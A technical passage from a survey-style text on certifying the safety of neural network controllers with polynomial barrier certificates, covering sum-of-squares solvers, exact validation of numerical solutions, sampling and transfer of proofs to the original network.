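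In practice, sums of squares did better than Bernstein coefficients. On a difficult problem with two variables, the best guaranteed probability was 0.412 with sums of squares and 0.176 with Bernstein coefficients. On an easy problem with three variables, the best results were 0.997 and 0.732, respectively. On a difficult problem with three variables, sums of squares reached 0.298, while the Bernstein method either gave a bound of 0 or ran out of its 8 gigabytes of memory. The Bernstein method's linear programs had up to 317,000 constraints, because each additional piece of the domain and each increase in degree adds more.

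Part of this difference comes from how the comparison was set up. Amorese and Lahijanian gave the sum-of-squares barriers twice the degree of the Bernstein ones to make them equally expressive. But the reported numbers of unknowns show that the degree was the total degree in both cases. In two variables, a Bernstein barrier of degree 6 has 28 coefficients, while the degree-12 sum-of-squares barrier paired with it has 91.

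Sums of squares seem to be faster, but with two variables their advantage in accuracy at equal degree is smaller than the headline figures suggest. On the difficult two-variable problem, barriers of degree 12 gave a bound of 0.176 in 101 seconds with the Bernstein method and 0.181 in 0.9 seconds with sums of squares. On the easy problem, at degree 8, the Bernstein method gave the better bound, 0.979 against 0.90. With three variables, sums of squares were clearly ahead, with 0.976 at degree 8 in 2.2 seconds against 0.650 at degree 7 in 10.3 seconds.

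A different linear relaxation keeps the Gram matrix but requires each diagonal entry to be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Such a matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and the search becomes a linear program. The requirement also rules out many valid proofs. In the hand-made certificate, the row for x has 0.856 on the diagonal and −1 beside it, so the matrix fails the test, although λ = −0.85 and ν = 1 would pass. Amorese and Lahijanian note that polynomials of this type cannot approximate every nonnegative function, so raising the degree may never lead to a proof. They recommend caution with Bernstein coefficients when B is unknown, and consider them better suited to bounding a known polynomial.

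## Turning the solver's numerical answer into a proof

When an SDP solver reports success, the floating-point Gram matrices it returns satisfy the sum-of-squares equations only approximately. A proof must therefore also show that an exact solution exists nearby.

### Why the answer is only approximate

An interior-point solver starts from a matrix Q, such as the identity, that has no negative eigenvalues but does not satisfy the equations. Each step then reduces the violation while keeping the eigenvalues positive (Roux, 2025, *Numerical Computations and Proofs*). The solver stops when the violation falls below a threshold, typically about 10⁻⁸ for coefficients of around 1. The simplex algorithm can solve linear programs exactly, because the feasible set has finitely many corners and the best value occurs at one of them. This method has no equivalent for SDPs because their feasible sets can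 have curved boundaries. Exact rational arithmetic would make an interior-point solver much slower without making its answer exact.

PENBMI, the bilinear solver in SRLBC, can also violate the inequalities slightly, because its exterior penalty method penalises violations but does not rule them out.

A numerical error as small as 10⁻⁸ can hide the fact that no solution exists. Suppose a solver searches for a number c that makes cx² + 2x a sum of squares. No such c exists, because for every c the polynomial is negative at some x just below zero. Yet for c = 10⁸, the matrix Q with rows (10⁻⁸, 1) and (1, 10⁸) has no negative eigenvalue, and with z = (1, x) it gives zᵀQz = 10⁸x² + 2x + 10⁻⁸. This differs from the required polynomial only by the constant 10⁻⁸, so a solver could accept c = 10⁸ as a solution.

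Roux gives an example from program verification, where an invariant plays the role that the set B ≥ 0 plays for a differential equation. The program starts with (x₁, x₂) in a disc of radius 1.5 and repeats two assignments: x₁ becomes x₁x₂, and x₂ then becomes −x₁. The solver SDPT3 proposed the invariant p ≥ 0 with

p = 1 + 2.46x₁² + 2.46x₂² − 2.46x₁²x₂² − 5 · 10⁻⁷(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴).

All the standard error measures for the solver's answer were below 10⁻⁸, but the invariant is false. After three rounds, a run from (1.06, 1.06) reaches about (−1.59, 1.59), where p is about −2.4.

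### Using the margins

SRLBC's constraints include two margins that can absorb the solver's error, δ₁ in the derivative condition and δ₂ in the condition on Xu. Every floating-point number is exactly a fraction, so an engineer can treat the returned coefficients as exact and compute the residual r, the polynomial by which the two sides of an equation differ. If no Gram matrix has a negative eigenvalue, and |r| ≤ δ₁ for every x in Ψ and every allowed ε, then L_f B ≥ λB throughout Ψ, which is all that the safety proof requires.

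*Formal Proofs for Nonlinear Optimization* (2014) describes a similar repair for lower bounds on polynomials. It converts the solver's numbers to fractions, computes the exact error polynomial and uses it to correct the bound. The method suits barrier certificates because Ψ is bounded, which keeps r small. But SRLBC's constraint on the initial region has no margin, so an engineer would have to add one or certify a slightly smaller region.

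A constant negative λ offers some protection even without δ₁. Suppose λ = −s and the derivative condition fails by at most η. Then b(t) = B(x(t)) satisfies b′ ≥ −sb − η, so b cannot fall below −η/s. With η = 10⁻⁸ and s = 1, B stays at or above −10⁻⁸, so any δ₂ greater than 10⁻⁸ keeps the run out of Xu. With λ = 0, B could fall indefinitely at a rate of 10⁻⁸, and the run could eventually reach Xu.

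### Comparing the residual with the smallest eigenvalue

*Validating numerical semidefinite programming solvers for polynomial invariants* (Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) presents a check that works on the Gram matrix Q itself and needs no bounded domain. Let p be the polynomial to be proved nonnegative, and let δ be the largest difference between a coefficient of p and the corresponding coefficient of zᵀQz. Then p = zᵀ(Q + E)z for some symmetric matrix E whose entries are at most δ in absolute value. If Q has s rows, adding E lowers the eigenvalues of Q by at most sδ. So if the smallest eigenvalue of Q is at least sδ, then Q + E has no negative eigenvalues and p is exactly a sum of squares.

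Take p = x⁴ − x² + 1 with z = (1, x, x²), and suppose that a careless solver returns the rows

- (1.001, 0, −0.752)
- (0, 0.498, 0)
- (−0.752, 0, 0.999)

This matrix represents 0.999x⁴ − 1.006x² + 1.001. The largest coefficient error is 0.006, so sδ = 3 · 0.006 = 0.018. The smallest eigenvalue of Q is about 0.248, almost fourteen times sδ, so p is a sum of squares.

Roux uses a Cholesky decomposition because computing the eigenvalue in floating-point arithmetic would introduce new rounding errors. The decomposition factors a matrix as RᵀR, and it breaks down at the square root of a negative number if the matrix has a negative eigenvalue. A theorem by Rump gives a small number c such that if the decomposition of Q − sδI − cI, where I is the identity matrix, succeeds in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, then Q − sδI has only positive eigenvalues. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and entries of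 around 1, c is about 10⁻¹⁰, while sδ is about 10⁻⁵. The check takes on the order of s³ operations, far fewer than solving the SDP takes. VSDP, a package for MATLAB and Octave, also validates solver output, using interval arithmetic to compute rigorous error bounds.

The eigenvalue test fails if Q's smallest eigenvalue is too close to zero. Maximising an objective during the search tends to push that eigenvalue towards zero, and SRLBC maximises the size of the certified initial region. In the hand-made certificate for the one-neuron example, the Gram matrix for the derivative condition has a smallest eigenvalue of 0.195 when λ = −1 and μ = 0.45. At the largest μ that this λ allows, about 0.72, the smallest eigenvalue is zero, so the test fails however small the residual is.

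Roux and his co-authors solve this problem by padding: they require Q − sδI, not just Q, to have no negative eigenvalues. They take δ from the solver's stopping threshold, which they know in advance. SRLBC could use padding in a second pass. An engineer would round the coefficients of B to short decimals, shrink the certified region slightly and solve for the multipliers again without maximising anything. Since B is now fixed, this is an ordinary SDP. Ren and Zhao check guessed certificates with SDPs that need the same validation.

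### Rounding to exact fractions

Another repair produces a Gram matrix that satisfies the equations exactly. *Sums of squares in Macaulay2* (2018) describes the standard procedure, which Peyrl and Parrilo published in 2008. The procedure rounds the entries of Q to fractions and then replaces the result with the nearest matrix that represents p. This projection spreads each coefficient error evenly over the entries that contribute to that coefficient.

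In the example, three entries contribute to x²: the middle one and the two corners with −0.752. Their sum is −1.006 instead of −1, so the projection adds 0.002 to each. It also corrects the other two diagonal entries to 1. The new rows are (1, 0, −3/4), (0, 1/2, 0) and (−3/4, 0, 1), which give the exact identity

x⁴ − x² + 1 = (x² − 3/4)² + x²/2 + 7/16.

Pythagoras' theorem gives a limit on how coarsely Q can be rounded. Let d be the distance from Q to the nearest exact Gram matrix, and let τ be the distance by which rounding moves Q, both measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes in the entries. The final matrix then lies within √(d² + τ²) of Q, and it has no negative eigenvalues if this bound is at most the smallest eigenvalue of Q. Here d is 0.004, so τ may be almost 0.248. Rounding every entry to one decimal place gives a τ of 0.068, well within this limit. The projection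 then changes the corners to −23/30 and the middle entry to 8/15, which gives another exact proof.

*On Exact Reznick, Hilbert-Artin and Putinar's Representations* (2018) compares this procedure with a method that first subtracts a small sum of squares from the polynomial to create a margin, then decomposes the rest numerically and uses the subtracted part to cancel the error exactly.

Exact fractions can prove inequalities that have no margin. The polynomial (x² − 1)² is zero at x = ±1, and its only Gram matrix without negative eigenvalues has an eigenvalue of zero. The eigenvalue test must therefore fail, but rounding the solver's answer to whole numbers gives a proof. Monniaux and Corbineau developed a method for such cases because the SDPs used to prove that a system of polynomial inequalities has no solution often have feasible sets with no interior.

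The disadvantages are heavy computation and unreliability. Roux notes that the fractions can grow very large during the exact eigenvalue check, that rounding tends to fail on large problems or complicated coefficients, and that some SDPs with rational data have only irrational solutions. Because a closed loop with a Bernstein polynomial has complicated coefficients and a robust controller usually leaves some margin, the floating-point check looks like the better first choice for neural controllers.

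Exact methods are still used elsewhere. *Certified bounds on optimization problems in quantum theory* (2025) turns approximate solutions into exact rational certificates by rounding and projection. *Sum-of-squares certificates for symmetric polynomials on the hypercube* (2026) does the same for a polynomial in eight variables and supplies scripts that recheck every coefficient. It proves that the Gram matrices have no negative eigenvalues by computing all their principal minors, which are the determinants of submatrices formed by choosing the same rows and columns. This is practical only for small matrices, since a matrix with 55 rows has 3.6 × 10¹⁶ principal minors. *Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules* (2026) covers proofs with multipliers, the form used for barrier conditions.

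*Exact Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Sums-Of-Squares Representation* (2011) already applied this idea to safety verification, recovering rational certificates for systems without neural networks. It first rounds the multipliers' matrices, then adjusts the one remaining matrix in each equation until the equation holds exactly.

### How many candidates survive

Roux and colleagues tried existing tools for guaranteed semidefinite programming on invariant problems and found them often inadequate, which led them to padding. Martin-Dorel and Roux (2017), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, give detailed results for the eigenvalue check. Their benchmarks include 18 candidate loop invariants from earlier studies, for programs with two to four variables:

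| Outcome | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Proved by the eigenvalue check | 8 |
| Known to be false | 3 |
| Known to be true, but not proved by the check | 2 |
| Undecided | 5 |

Fewer than half of the candidates passed, and at least one in six was wrong. These were hard problems, with polynomials of degree up to 30, so the failure rate for quadratic barrier certificates may be much lower. But the false invariants came from published work.

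The eight successful proofs took between 0.13 and 151 seconds each, mostly for solving the SDP. Martin-Dorel and Roux also built ValidSDP, which repeats the check inside Coq, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only after verifying every logical step. ValidSDP proved seven of the eight, in 11 to 502 seconds. Much of the extra time went into emulating floating-point arithmetic, which Coq has supported natively since 2019. ValidSDP still works with the current version of Coq, now called Rocq. In a December 2025 demonstration, Roux used it to prove a large polynomial in three variables nonnegative in 0.46 seconds.

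The rounding method of Monniaux and Corbineau proved only one of the 18 invariants. Of 17 inequalities from Flyspeck, the computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture about sphere packing, rounding and ValidSDP each proved 13, including two that the other did not. If one method fails, the other is therefore worth trying.

### Letting a satisfiability solver decide

*Synthesizing Barrier Certificates of Neural Network Controlled Continuous Systems via Approximations* (Sha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses the polynomial system only to propose candidates for B. A satisfiability-modulo-theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides logical formulas containing arithmetic, then checks which candidates are real certificates. For the derivative condition, it searches for a state x in Ψ with B(x) = 0 and L_f B(x) ≤ 0. If it proves that no such state exists, the condition holds. When the formula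 contains the original network k instead of k̃, neither rounding in the numerical solver nor a wrong μ can produce a false proof, so a sampled estimate of μ is good enough for finding candidates.

Exact answers may be impossible to compute for tanh and sigmoid networks, so some SMT solvers, such as dReal, use δ-decidability instead. The user chooses a small δ > 0, unrelated to the coefficient error above, and the solver returns one of two answers. "Unsatisfiable" is an exact proof that no counterexample exists. "δ-satisfiable" means only that some state satisfies the conditions for a counterexample after they are loosened by δ, here to |B(x)| ≤ δ and L_f B(x) ≤ δ. Over a bounded domain, an algorithm can always reach one of these answers. The solver never accepts a false certificate, though it may reject a valid one that has too little margin. For the one-neuron example with B = 0.6 − x²,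 a δ as large as 0.5 still leads to a proof.

Solvers of this kind usually cut the domain into boxes and bound the functions on each box with interval arithmetic. Five intervals are enough for the one-neuron example. B is positive on [−0.7, 0.7] and negative on [0.85, 1] and [−1, −0.85], so it has no zeros on these three intervals. On [0.7, 0.85], the term 2 tanh(2x) is at least 1.77, so L_f B = 2x(2 tanh(2x) − x) is at least 1.4 · (1.77 − 0.85) ≈ 1.29. By symmetry, the same bound holds on [−0.85, −0.7].

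With n state variables, the boxes must cover the (n − 1)-dimensional zero level set of B. If the bounds are tight enough only on boxes a hundredth as wide as the domain, the solver needs roughly 100 boxes for two variables, 10,000 for three and 10¹⁶ for nine. A deep network increases the number further, because interval bounds loosen with every layer.

Exact algorithms exist for purely polynomial questions, but they also scale badly. Roux reports that the SMT solver Z3 ran for several days without proving or refuting a quadratic invariant for a linear controller with three state variables. A solver that used sums of squares with the eigenvalue check proved the invariant in a fraction of a second.

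### Which tools for neural controllers include a check

Besides Sha and colleagues' method, two earlier approaches have reported SMT-solver checks, according to Yang and colleagues. One, nncontroller, trains a controller and a barrier function together, then verifies the barrier function. The other uses reinforcement learning to train a controller around a barrier function that the user supplies.

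SRLBC does not check the solver's numerical answer. Yang and colleagues use PENBMI's solution directly as the certificate and describe the procedure as sound. It would be sound if PENBMI solved the constraints exactly, but it does not. Their comparison of running times with nncontroller is therefore between a tool without a final check and one with it. Computing time is not a good reason to omit the check. With nine state variables and a derivative condition of degree 8, the Gram matrix has 1,001 rows, and an ordinary computer can perform a Cholesky decomposition of that size in less than a second.

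## What a certificate implies for the original network

A certificate that passes the exact check proves that the polynomial system ẋ = f(x, k̃(x) + ε) is safe. The physical system runs the network k, so extending the proof to it requires another argument.

### The transfer theorem

Suppose that

- |k(x) − k̃(x)| ≤ μ for every x in Ψ;
- B(x) ≥ 0 for every x in Θ, and B(x) < 0 for every x in Xu;
- ∇B(x) · f(x, k̃(x) + ε) > 0 for every x in Ψ with B(x) = 0 and every ε between −μ and μ.

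Then the closed loop ẋ = f(x, k(x)) is safe.

To prove this, take any run x(t) of the network's closed loop that starts in Θ and stays in Ψ up to time T. Define ε(t) = k(x(t)) − k̃(x(t)). Since x(t) lies in Ψ, ε(t) stays between −μ and μ. The input k(x(t)) equals k̃(x(t)) + ε(t), so

ẋ(t) = f(x(t), k̃(x(t)) + ε(t)).

The run is therefore also a run of the disturbed polynomial system for one particular disturbance. The barrier theorem rules out an unsafe state at any time T for every disturbance of size at most μ, including this one.

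The system's trajectory under the network may drift far from that of the undisturbed loop ẋ = f(x, k̃(x)) without invalidating the proof, because the proof never compares the two.

The theorem also has a pointwise form. At a state where B = 0, setting ε = k(x) − k̃(x) in the last condition gives ∇B(x) · f(x, k(x)) > 0. So B is itself a barrier certificate for the original loop, and k̃ is no longer needed once B is known. The approximation error then matters only where B = 0. In the one-neuron example with the Bernstein cubic, the error there is 0.21, half its maximum over Ψ.

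### What a failed search means

If the solver finds no B, the network could still be either safe or unsafe. The disturbed system has many runs that the network never produces, and one unsafe run among them is enough to rule out a certificate. Even if all the disturbed system's runs are safe, the solver may fail to find a certificate that exists.

Showing that a controller is unsafe requires an actual unsafe run. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes a method that looks for one whenever a proof fails. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its designers compressed a large table of turn advisories into 45 neural networks. The method rounds the state to a grid before passing it to a network and works backwards from the collision states. If it reaches a permitted starting state, it refines the grid until either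 the path disappears or the original networks also cause a collision.

Bak and Tran found such collisions even though they assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight. These favourable assumptions strengthen the finding, because the real system must handle intruders that fly straight. A proof of safety that relied on them would be weaker, because it would not cover an intruder that turns.

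### Every controller within μ of the polynomial

The transfer proof relies only on the network staying within μ of k̃, so the same B certifies every locally Lipschitz controller that stays within μ of k̃, whatever its architecture or training.

A certificate can remain valid after small changes to the network's weights. In the one-neuron example, sampling gave a proven error bound of 0.45, and B = 0.6 − x² works for every μ below 0.84. The network's output can therefore change by up to 0.39 anywhere in Ψ without invalidating the certificate. Changing the output weight from −2 to −a changes the output by at most 0.964 · |a − 2|, so the certificate covers every a from 1.6 to 2.4.

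For a deep network, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, give a general bound. Let a ReLU network have d weight matrices Wᵢ and no added constants, and let its inputs have length at most R. If each matrix changes by some Uᵢ with ‖Uᵢ‖ ≤ ‖Wᵢ‖/d, the output changes by at most

e · R · ∏‖Wᵢ‖ · Σ ‖Uᵢ‖/‖Wᵢ‖, with e ≈ 2.718.

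The same argument works for tanh, which is also zero at 0 and has slope at most 1. In the one-neuron example, this argument allows the output weight to change by up to 3.6%, whereas the direct calculation allows up to 20%.

With six weight matrices, R = 1 and a spare margin of 0.39, the bound allows each matrix to change by 0.6% if the product of norms is 4, but by only 0.0024% if the product is 1,000. Storing the weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers changes a 30 × 30 matrix by up to about 0.27%, so the bound allows this rounding in the first case but not in the second.

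Comparing the two networks directly gives a tighter answer. Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, join an original network and a smaller replacement into one larger network whose last layer subtracts one output from the other. A tool that bounds network outputs can then bound the distance between the two. If this distance plus the proven error of the old network is at most the μ that B tolerates, the old certificate covers the new network without another search. Xiang and Shao then enclose the original's outputs by enlarging the replacement's output set, but the radius they print is half the distance when it should be the full distance. For example, two constant networks with outputs 1 and 0 are a distance 1 apart, and a ball of radius 1/2 around 0 does not contain 1.

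The error should also include rounding in the network's own computation. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents techniques that efficiently find cases where two network verifiers give wrong guarantees because of rounding. A barrier proof can account for this rounding error by adding a bound on it to μ.

### The assumptions behind the proof

For a real machine, the theorem depends on six assumptions:

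- every run stays in Ψ;
- the error bound μ holds everywhere in Ψ;
- the function f describes the physical system correctly;
- the network receives the exact state;
- the actuator applies exactly the input that the network returns;
- the input changes continuously with the state.

The bound μ is a mathematical claim, which Lipschitz constants or cell-by-cell bounds can prove. The others concern the machine and its surroundings.

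**Model error.** Suppose the true one-neuron system is ẋ = (1 + a)x + u. The certificate still holds for every a up to 0.5, because the spare 0.39 at the zero level, x ≈ 0.775, covers the extra term ax. Here ε can account for the model error because the error enters the same equation as the input. In SRLBC's Van der Pol example, the input acts only on ẋ₂, so ε cannot represent an error in ẋ₁. Such an error needs a separate disturbance variable with its own bound and multiplier.

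Prajna and Jadbabaie offer two refinements for cases where we know something other than a fixed range for the model error. If the disturbance is an unknown constant, such as a mass, B may depend on it as well as on x, which allows more certificates. If the model leaves out part of the dynamics, we may know only that the integral of some function φ(x, d) over any run is nonnegative. It is then enough that L_f B ≥ σφ(x, d) for all x and d, with a constant σ ≥ 0, because integrating this inequality shows that B never falls below its starting value.

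Without a usable model, one can learn a certificate from observed runs, as in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025). The guarantee is then probabilistic and applies to newly sampled runs.

**Measurement error.** If the sensor reading is off by at most r, the network's output changes by at most Lr, so the proof still holds if it uses μ + Lr in place of μ. The Lipschitz bound L must also hold slightly outside Ψ, where some readings may fall. In the one-neuron example L = 4, so the spare 0.39 covers errors of up to 0.097. Steep networks tolerate far less error: for the cart controller with a Lipschitz bound of 874.5, an error of 0.001 can add 0.87 to μ, compared with 0.015 after retraining.

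A certificate that is correct for the unclipped loop may not hold when the actuator clips the network's output. Suppose the actuator in the one-neuron example is limited to ±0.45. At x = 0.5 the network returns −1.52, but the actuator applies only −0.45, so the state moves outwards and reaches 0.9 after ln 9 ≈ 2.2 units of time. With a limit of ±1.5, the state still moves inwards at the zero level of B, so B remains valid.

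*Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) notes that black-box policies from reinforcement learning are not guaranteed to respect actuator limits. The remedy is to include clipping to those limits in k before building the polynomial. Clipping never makes a function steeper, so the same L still applies.

The same survey describes a safety monitor that tracks the rate of change of B during operation. If the rate violates the derivative condition, the certificate no longer guarantees safety and the machine should switch to a fail-safe mode. The monitor can catch a wrong model or a faulty sensor that the proof did not allow for, but switching preserves safety only if the fail-safe mode is safe from the current state.

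### Digital control

A computer reads the state every Δ seconds, evaluates the network and holds the output until the next reading. Huang and colleagues define the controlled system this way, as do Xiang and Shao. SRLBC's training algorithm also moves the state in discrete steps, but its verifier checks the continuous loop, in which the input updates at every instant.

Whether the system is safe can depend on this difference. In the one-neuron example with Δ = 0.9, a run that starts at 0.5 receives the input −1.52 for the whole interval. It passes the origin, enters the unsafe set and is at −0.99 when the controller next reads the state.

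For shorter intervals, the effect of holding is one more bounded error. Let M be an upper limit on the speed ‖f(x, u)‖ for all x in Ψ and all inputs the network can give. If tᵢ is the last sampling time, the state has moved by at most MΔ since then, so

|k(x(tᵢ)) − k(x(t))| ≤ LMΔ.

Adding the approximation error gives

|k(x(tᵢ)) − k̃(x(t))| ≤ μ + LMΔ.

The held input therefore equals k̃(x(t)) + ε(t) with |ε(t)| ≤ μ + LMΔ, and the transfer proof still works with this larger bound in place of μ. The error ε(t) jumps at the sampling times, but the barrier proof uses only the right-hand derivative of B with respect to time, which still exists. The guarantee also covers the states between samples. If the computer needs c seconds to evaluate the network, the input may depend on a state that is Δ + c seconds old, and the bound becomes μ + LM(Δ + c).

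Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, use the same limit on the state's movement and show that it improves on an earlier one that grows exponentially with Δ. They also give a sharper condition based on curvature. While the input is constant, B has a second derivative along the run. Suppose this is never below −η, and suppose that at each sampling time

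Ḃ ≥ −(γ/Δ) · B + Δη/2, for some γ between 0 and 1.

Integrating twice shows that after a further time τ ≤ Δ,

B(x(tᵢ + τ)) ≥ (1 − γτ/Δ) · B(x(tᵢ)) + (η/2) · τ(Δ − τ).

Both terms on the right are nonnegative, so the run cannot cross the zero level before the next sample. Breeden and colleagues prove that the margin Δη/2 is at most half the margin their first-order argument requires.

In the one-neuron example with B = 0.6 − x² and a proven approximation error of 0.45, the methods give these limits:

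| Method | Sampling period Δ |
|---|---|
| LMΔ, with M = 2.93 for all states and inputs | proved safe up to 0.033 |
| The same, using the speed that the network's own input causes | proved safe up to 0.087 |
| Curvature condition | proved safe up to 0.21 |
| Exact calculation for the region B ≥ 0 | safe up to 0.81 |
| Run from 0.5 | unsafe from 0.87 |

Under the simplest bound, the sampling rate is about 25 times what this certificate requires. Much of the excess comes from using L = 4, the network's slope at the origin, when its slope at the zero level is only 0.66.

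The allowances for different errors add together. With Δ = 0.01 and readings off by up to 0.02, the simple bounds use 0.12 and 0.08 of the spare 0.39, which leaves 0.19 for model error and changed weights.

Most sampled-data results concern controllers that choose their input at each sample to satisfy a barrier condition. A trained network does not choose its input this way, so an engineer has to prove in advance that the condition holds for every state with B ≥ 0. The same margins still apply. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) compares the barrier's values at the two ends of a sampling interval and requires a margin of at least the barrier's steepest slope times the speed limit times Δ. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) allows the state to go slightly past the zero level and proves that it never leaves a slightly larger set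 if the holding error is small enough. That suffices here if the larger set still avoids Xu. Since B = 0.6 − x² is at most −0.21 on Xu, B can fall to −0.2 without the state becoming unsafe. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) bounds the movement between samples for groups of cooperating agents, and *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) covers delayed inputs.

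Chaubey and colleagues apply the curvature margin to a safety filter, a program that changes a controller's input as little as possible to keep B nonnegative. With Δ = 0.05 seconds, the system stayed safe in simulation for all 943 start-and-goal pairs. But they estimated η by numerical search, without proof, and they do not guarantee that the filter always has an admissible input.

Checking safety only at the sampling times can miss collisions between them. Bak and Tran test for collisions once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at the model's top speeds close at 2,400 feet per second, so they can cross the whole 1,000-foot collision zone in 0.42 seconds, between two tests. The collisions that Bak and Tran found remain valid, but their proof of safety for a restricted range of aircraft speeds covers only the tested instants. They note that standard methods could extend the analysis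 to continuous time.

### What the certificate does not imply

A barrier certificate does not show that the system reaches a goal. The certificate B(x) = 0.6 − x² covers every controller within 0.84 of the Bernstein cubic k̃, including k̃ + 0.5. Under k̃ the state approaches 0, while under k̃ + 0.5 it comes to rest at about 0.40. B therefore cannot prove any property that holds for only one of these controllers. It also does not show how much reward a controller earns, how much energy it uses or how smoothly the machine moves.

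The certificate also does not cover starting states where B is negative, though some of them may be safe. For example, the one-neuron loop moves straight back towards the origin from x = 0.85, but B = 0.6 − x² is negative there, so it does not prove that starting state safe.

The unsafe set is also fixed in advance. If a new obstacle appears where B is already negative, the old certificate still works. Otherwise the certificate has to change, and perhaps the controller too. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes them only in a box around the obstacle and keeps the original network and certificate elsewhere. Extra conditions on runs that enter or leave the box ensure the two certificates fit together. The method first tries to repair the certificate alone, then changes the controller inside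 the box, and retrains there only as a last resort. It succeeded in every test, on four benchmarks with five new obstacles. Complete retraining failed in most cases and took 17.3 times as long on average where it succeeded. The repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward than the originals. The certificates cover only discrete time steps, so states between steps need a separate margin.

### Runs that leave the domain

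Yang and colleagues define safety only for the part of a run before it first leaves Ψ, and Prajna and Jadbabaie's theorem has the same restriction. A certificate can therefore guarantee very little. Suppose that in the one-neuron setting only the states from 0.9 to 1 are unsafe and the controller always returns −2. Then B = 0.6 − x is a valid certificate, since it is at least 0.1 on Θ, is at most −0.3 on the unsafe set, and increases at a rate of 1.4 where it is zero. But a run from 0 leaves Ψ at −1 after 0.41 units of time, and x then keeps decreasing without bound. The system is safe under this definition even if the states below −1 are dangerous.

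Outside Ψ, the model may be wrong, the error bound no longer holds, and the network may not have been trained there. A run that leaves Ψ could even re-enter it inside the unsafe set. Runs do leave Ψ in SRLBC's Van der Pol example.

The general repair is to count leaving as unsafe by also requiring

B(x) < 0 for every x on the boundary of Ψ.

A run that starts in Θ would have to reach the boundary of Ψ before leaving it. Until then the run is in Ψ, so the barrier theorem applies and shows that it never reaches the boundary. This proves that the run stays in Ψ, so we no longer have to assume it. For a box with n variables, the boundary condition adds 2n constraints to the sum-of-squares program, one for each face. One variable is constant on each face, so these constraints are smaller than the others. The original one-neuron certificate already satisfies them, because B(±1) = −0.4.

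Alternatively, one can prove that Ψ is invariant by showing that the closed loop points inwards everywhere on its boundary. At x = 1, the one-neuron loop with the cubic moves inwards at 0.93, which the error of 0.45 can't reverse, so the loop can't leave Ψ there. This approach usually fails for mechanical systems when Ψ is a box, because any state with positive velocity moves outwards at the face where the position is largest. The input can't prevent this because it acts on the velocity. The condition B < 0 on the boundary avoids the problem, since the region B ≥ 0 can exclude states close to the edge and moving towards it.

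### Dynamics that are not polynomial

All of this assumes that f is a polynomial, but most robots' equations of motion contain sines and cosines. Yang and colleagues report that SRLBC also solved the classical cart-pole problem, whose dynamics are not polynomial, but leave the details to future work.

One approach treats f the same way as the network, replacing each non-polynomial term with a polynomial and an error bound. For example, sin θ differs from θ − θ³/6 by at most 1/120 when |θ| ≤ 1. Each error becomes another disturbance in the equation where the term occurs. A low-degree polynomial is too inaccurate over a full turn, so one divides the range of angles into sectors. Chaubey and colleagues use straight lines in each sector, with errors of up to 0.21 for 4 sectors and 0.019 for 16. With 16 sectors, the derivative condition splits into 64 conditions, one for each combination of extreme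 errors in each sector.

Their lifting method avoids the error by adding variables. It adapts a technique that Papachristodoulou and Prajna published in 2005 for analysing stability. A simple wheeled robot has position (x₁, x₂), heading θ, speed v and turning rate ω, and moves according to

ẋ₁ = v cos θ, ẋ₂ = v sin θ, θ̇ = ω.

With c = cos θ and s = sin θ, the chain rule gives

ẋ₁ = cv, ẋ₂ = sv, ċ = −sω, ṡ = cω,

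which is polynomial. The constraint c² + s² = 1 enters the sum-of-squares program as an equation.

The lifted system describes the original exactly. If x(t) is a run of the robot, then x(t) together with cos θ(t) and sin θ(t) satisfies the lifted equations. Since only one lifted run starts from each state, every lifted run that starts with c = cos θ and s = sin θ has this form. Substituting cos θ for c and sin θ for s therefore turns a certificate for the lifted system into one for the robot.

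For some functions, the polynomial constraints allow extra states. For y = eˣ, the only constraint is y ≥ 0. The proof is still sound, but it must also cover combinations of x and y that never occur, so it may fail even when the system is safe. Fractions, which appear in the cart-pole equations, can also be lifted. A new variable w = 1/D, with the constraint wD = 1, replaces division by a polynomial D that is never zero.

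Chaubey and colleagues compared lifting with 16 sectors on two models, a turning vehicle and a planar multirotor. They estimated the share of 10,000 random states that each certificate covers and the time the search took to come within one percentage point of its best result:

| Model | Lifting | 16 sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Turning vehicle | 55.9% in 5.9 min | 51.1% in 32.8 min |
| Planar multirotor | 56.0% in 114 min | 51.9% in 170 min |

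Lifting also removes an inconsistency at the ends of the angle range. The headings −π and π are the same direction, but a polynomial in θ can take different values there. Without an extra constraint, the sector-based certificate for the turning vehicle had opposite signs at −π and π for 38.66% of the tested states.

In these experiments the search also chose a polynomial control law. For a trained network, lifting represents f exactly, but the error from approximating k by k̃ remains. Lifting works best if the network receives cos θ and sin θ as inputs, because k̃ is then a polynomial in c and s, and θ is not needed as a variable. If the network receives θ itself, θ must remain a variable, and no polynomial equation relates it to c and s.

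Lifting also has to come before accounting for sampling, because a simple discrete step of length Δ turns c² + s² = 1 into c² + s² = 1 + ω²Δ², so the state no longer satisfies the constraint. Chaubey and colleagues therefore compute the certificate in continuous time and then add the margin for held inputs.

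## Retraining when the search fails, with a published example recomputed

A certificate search may succeed for some starting states in Θ and fail for the rest. SRLBC therefore looks for the largest set of starting states that a barrier certificate can cover. If that set contains Θ, the loop of training and verification ends. Otherwise, SRLBC uses the partial certificate to guide another round of training.

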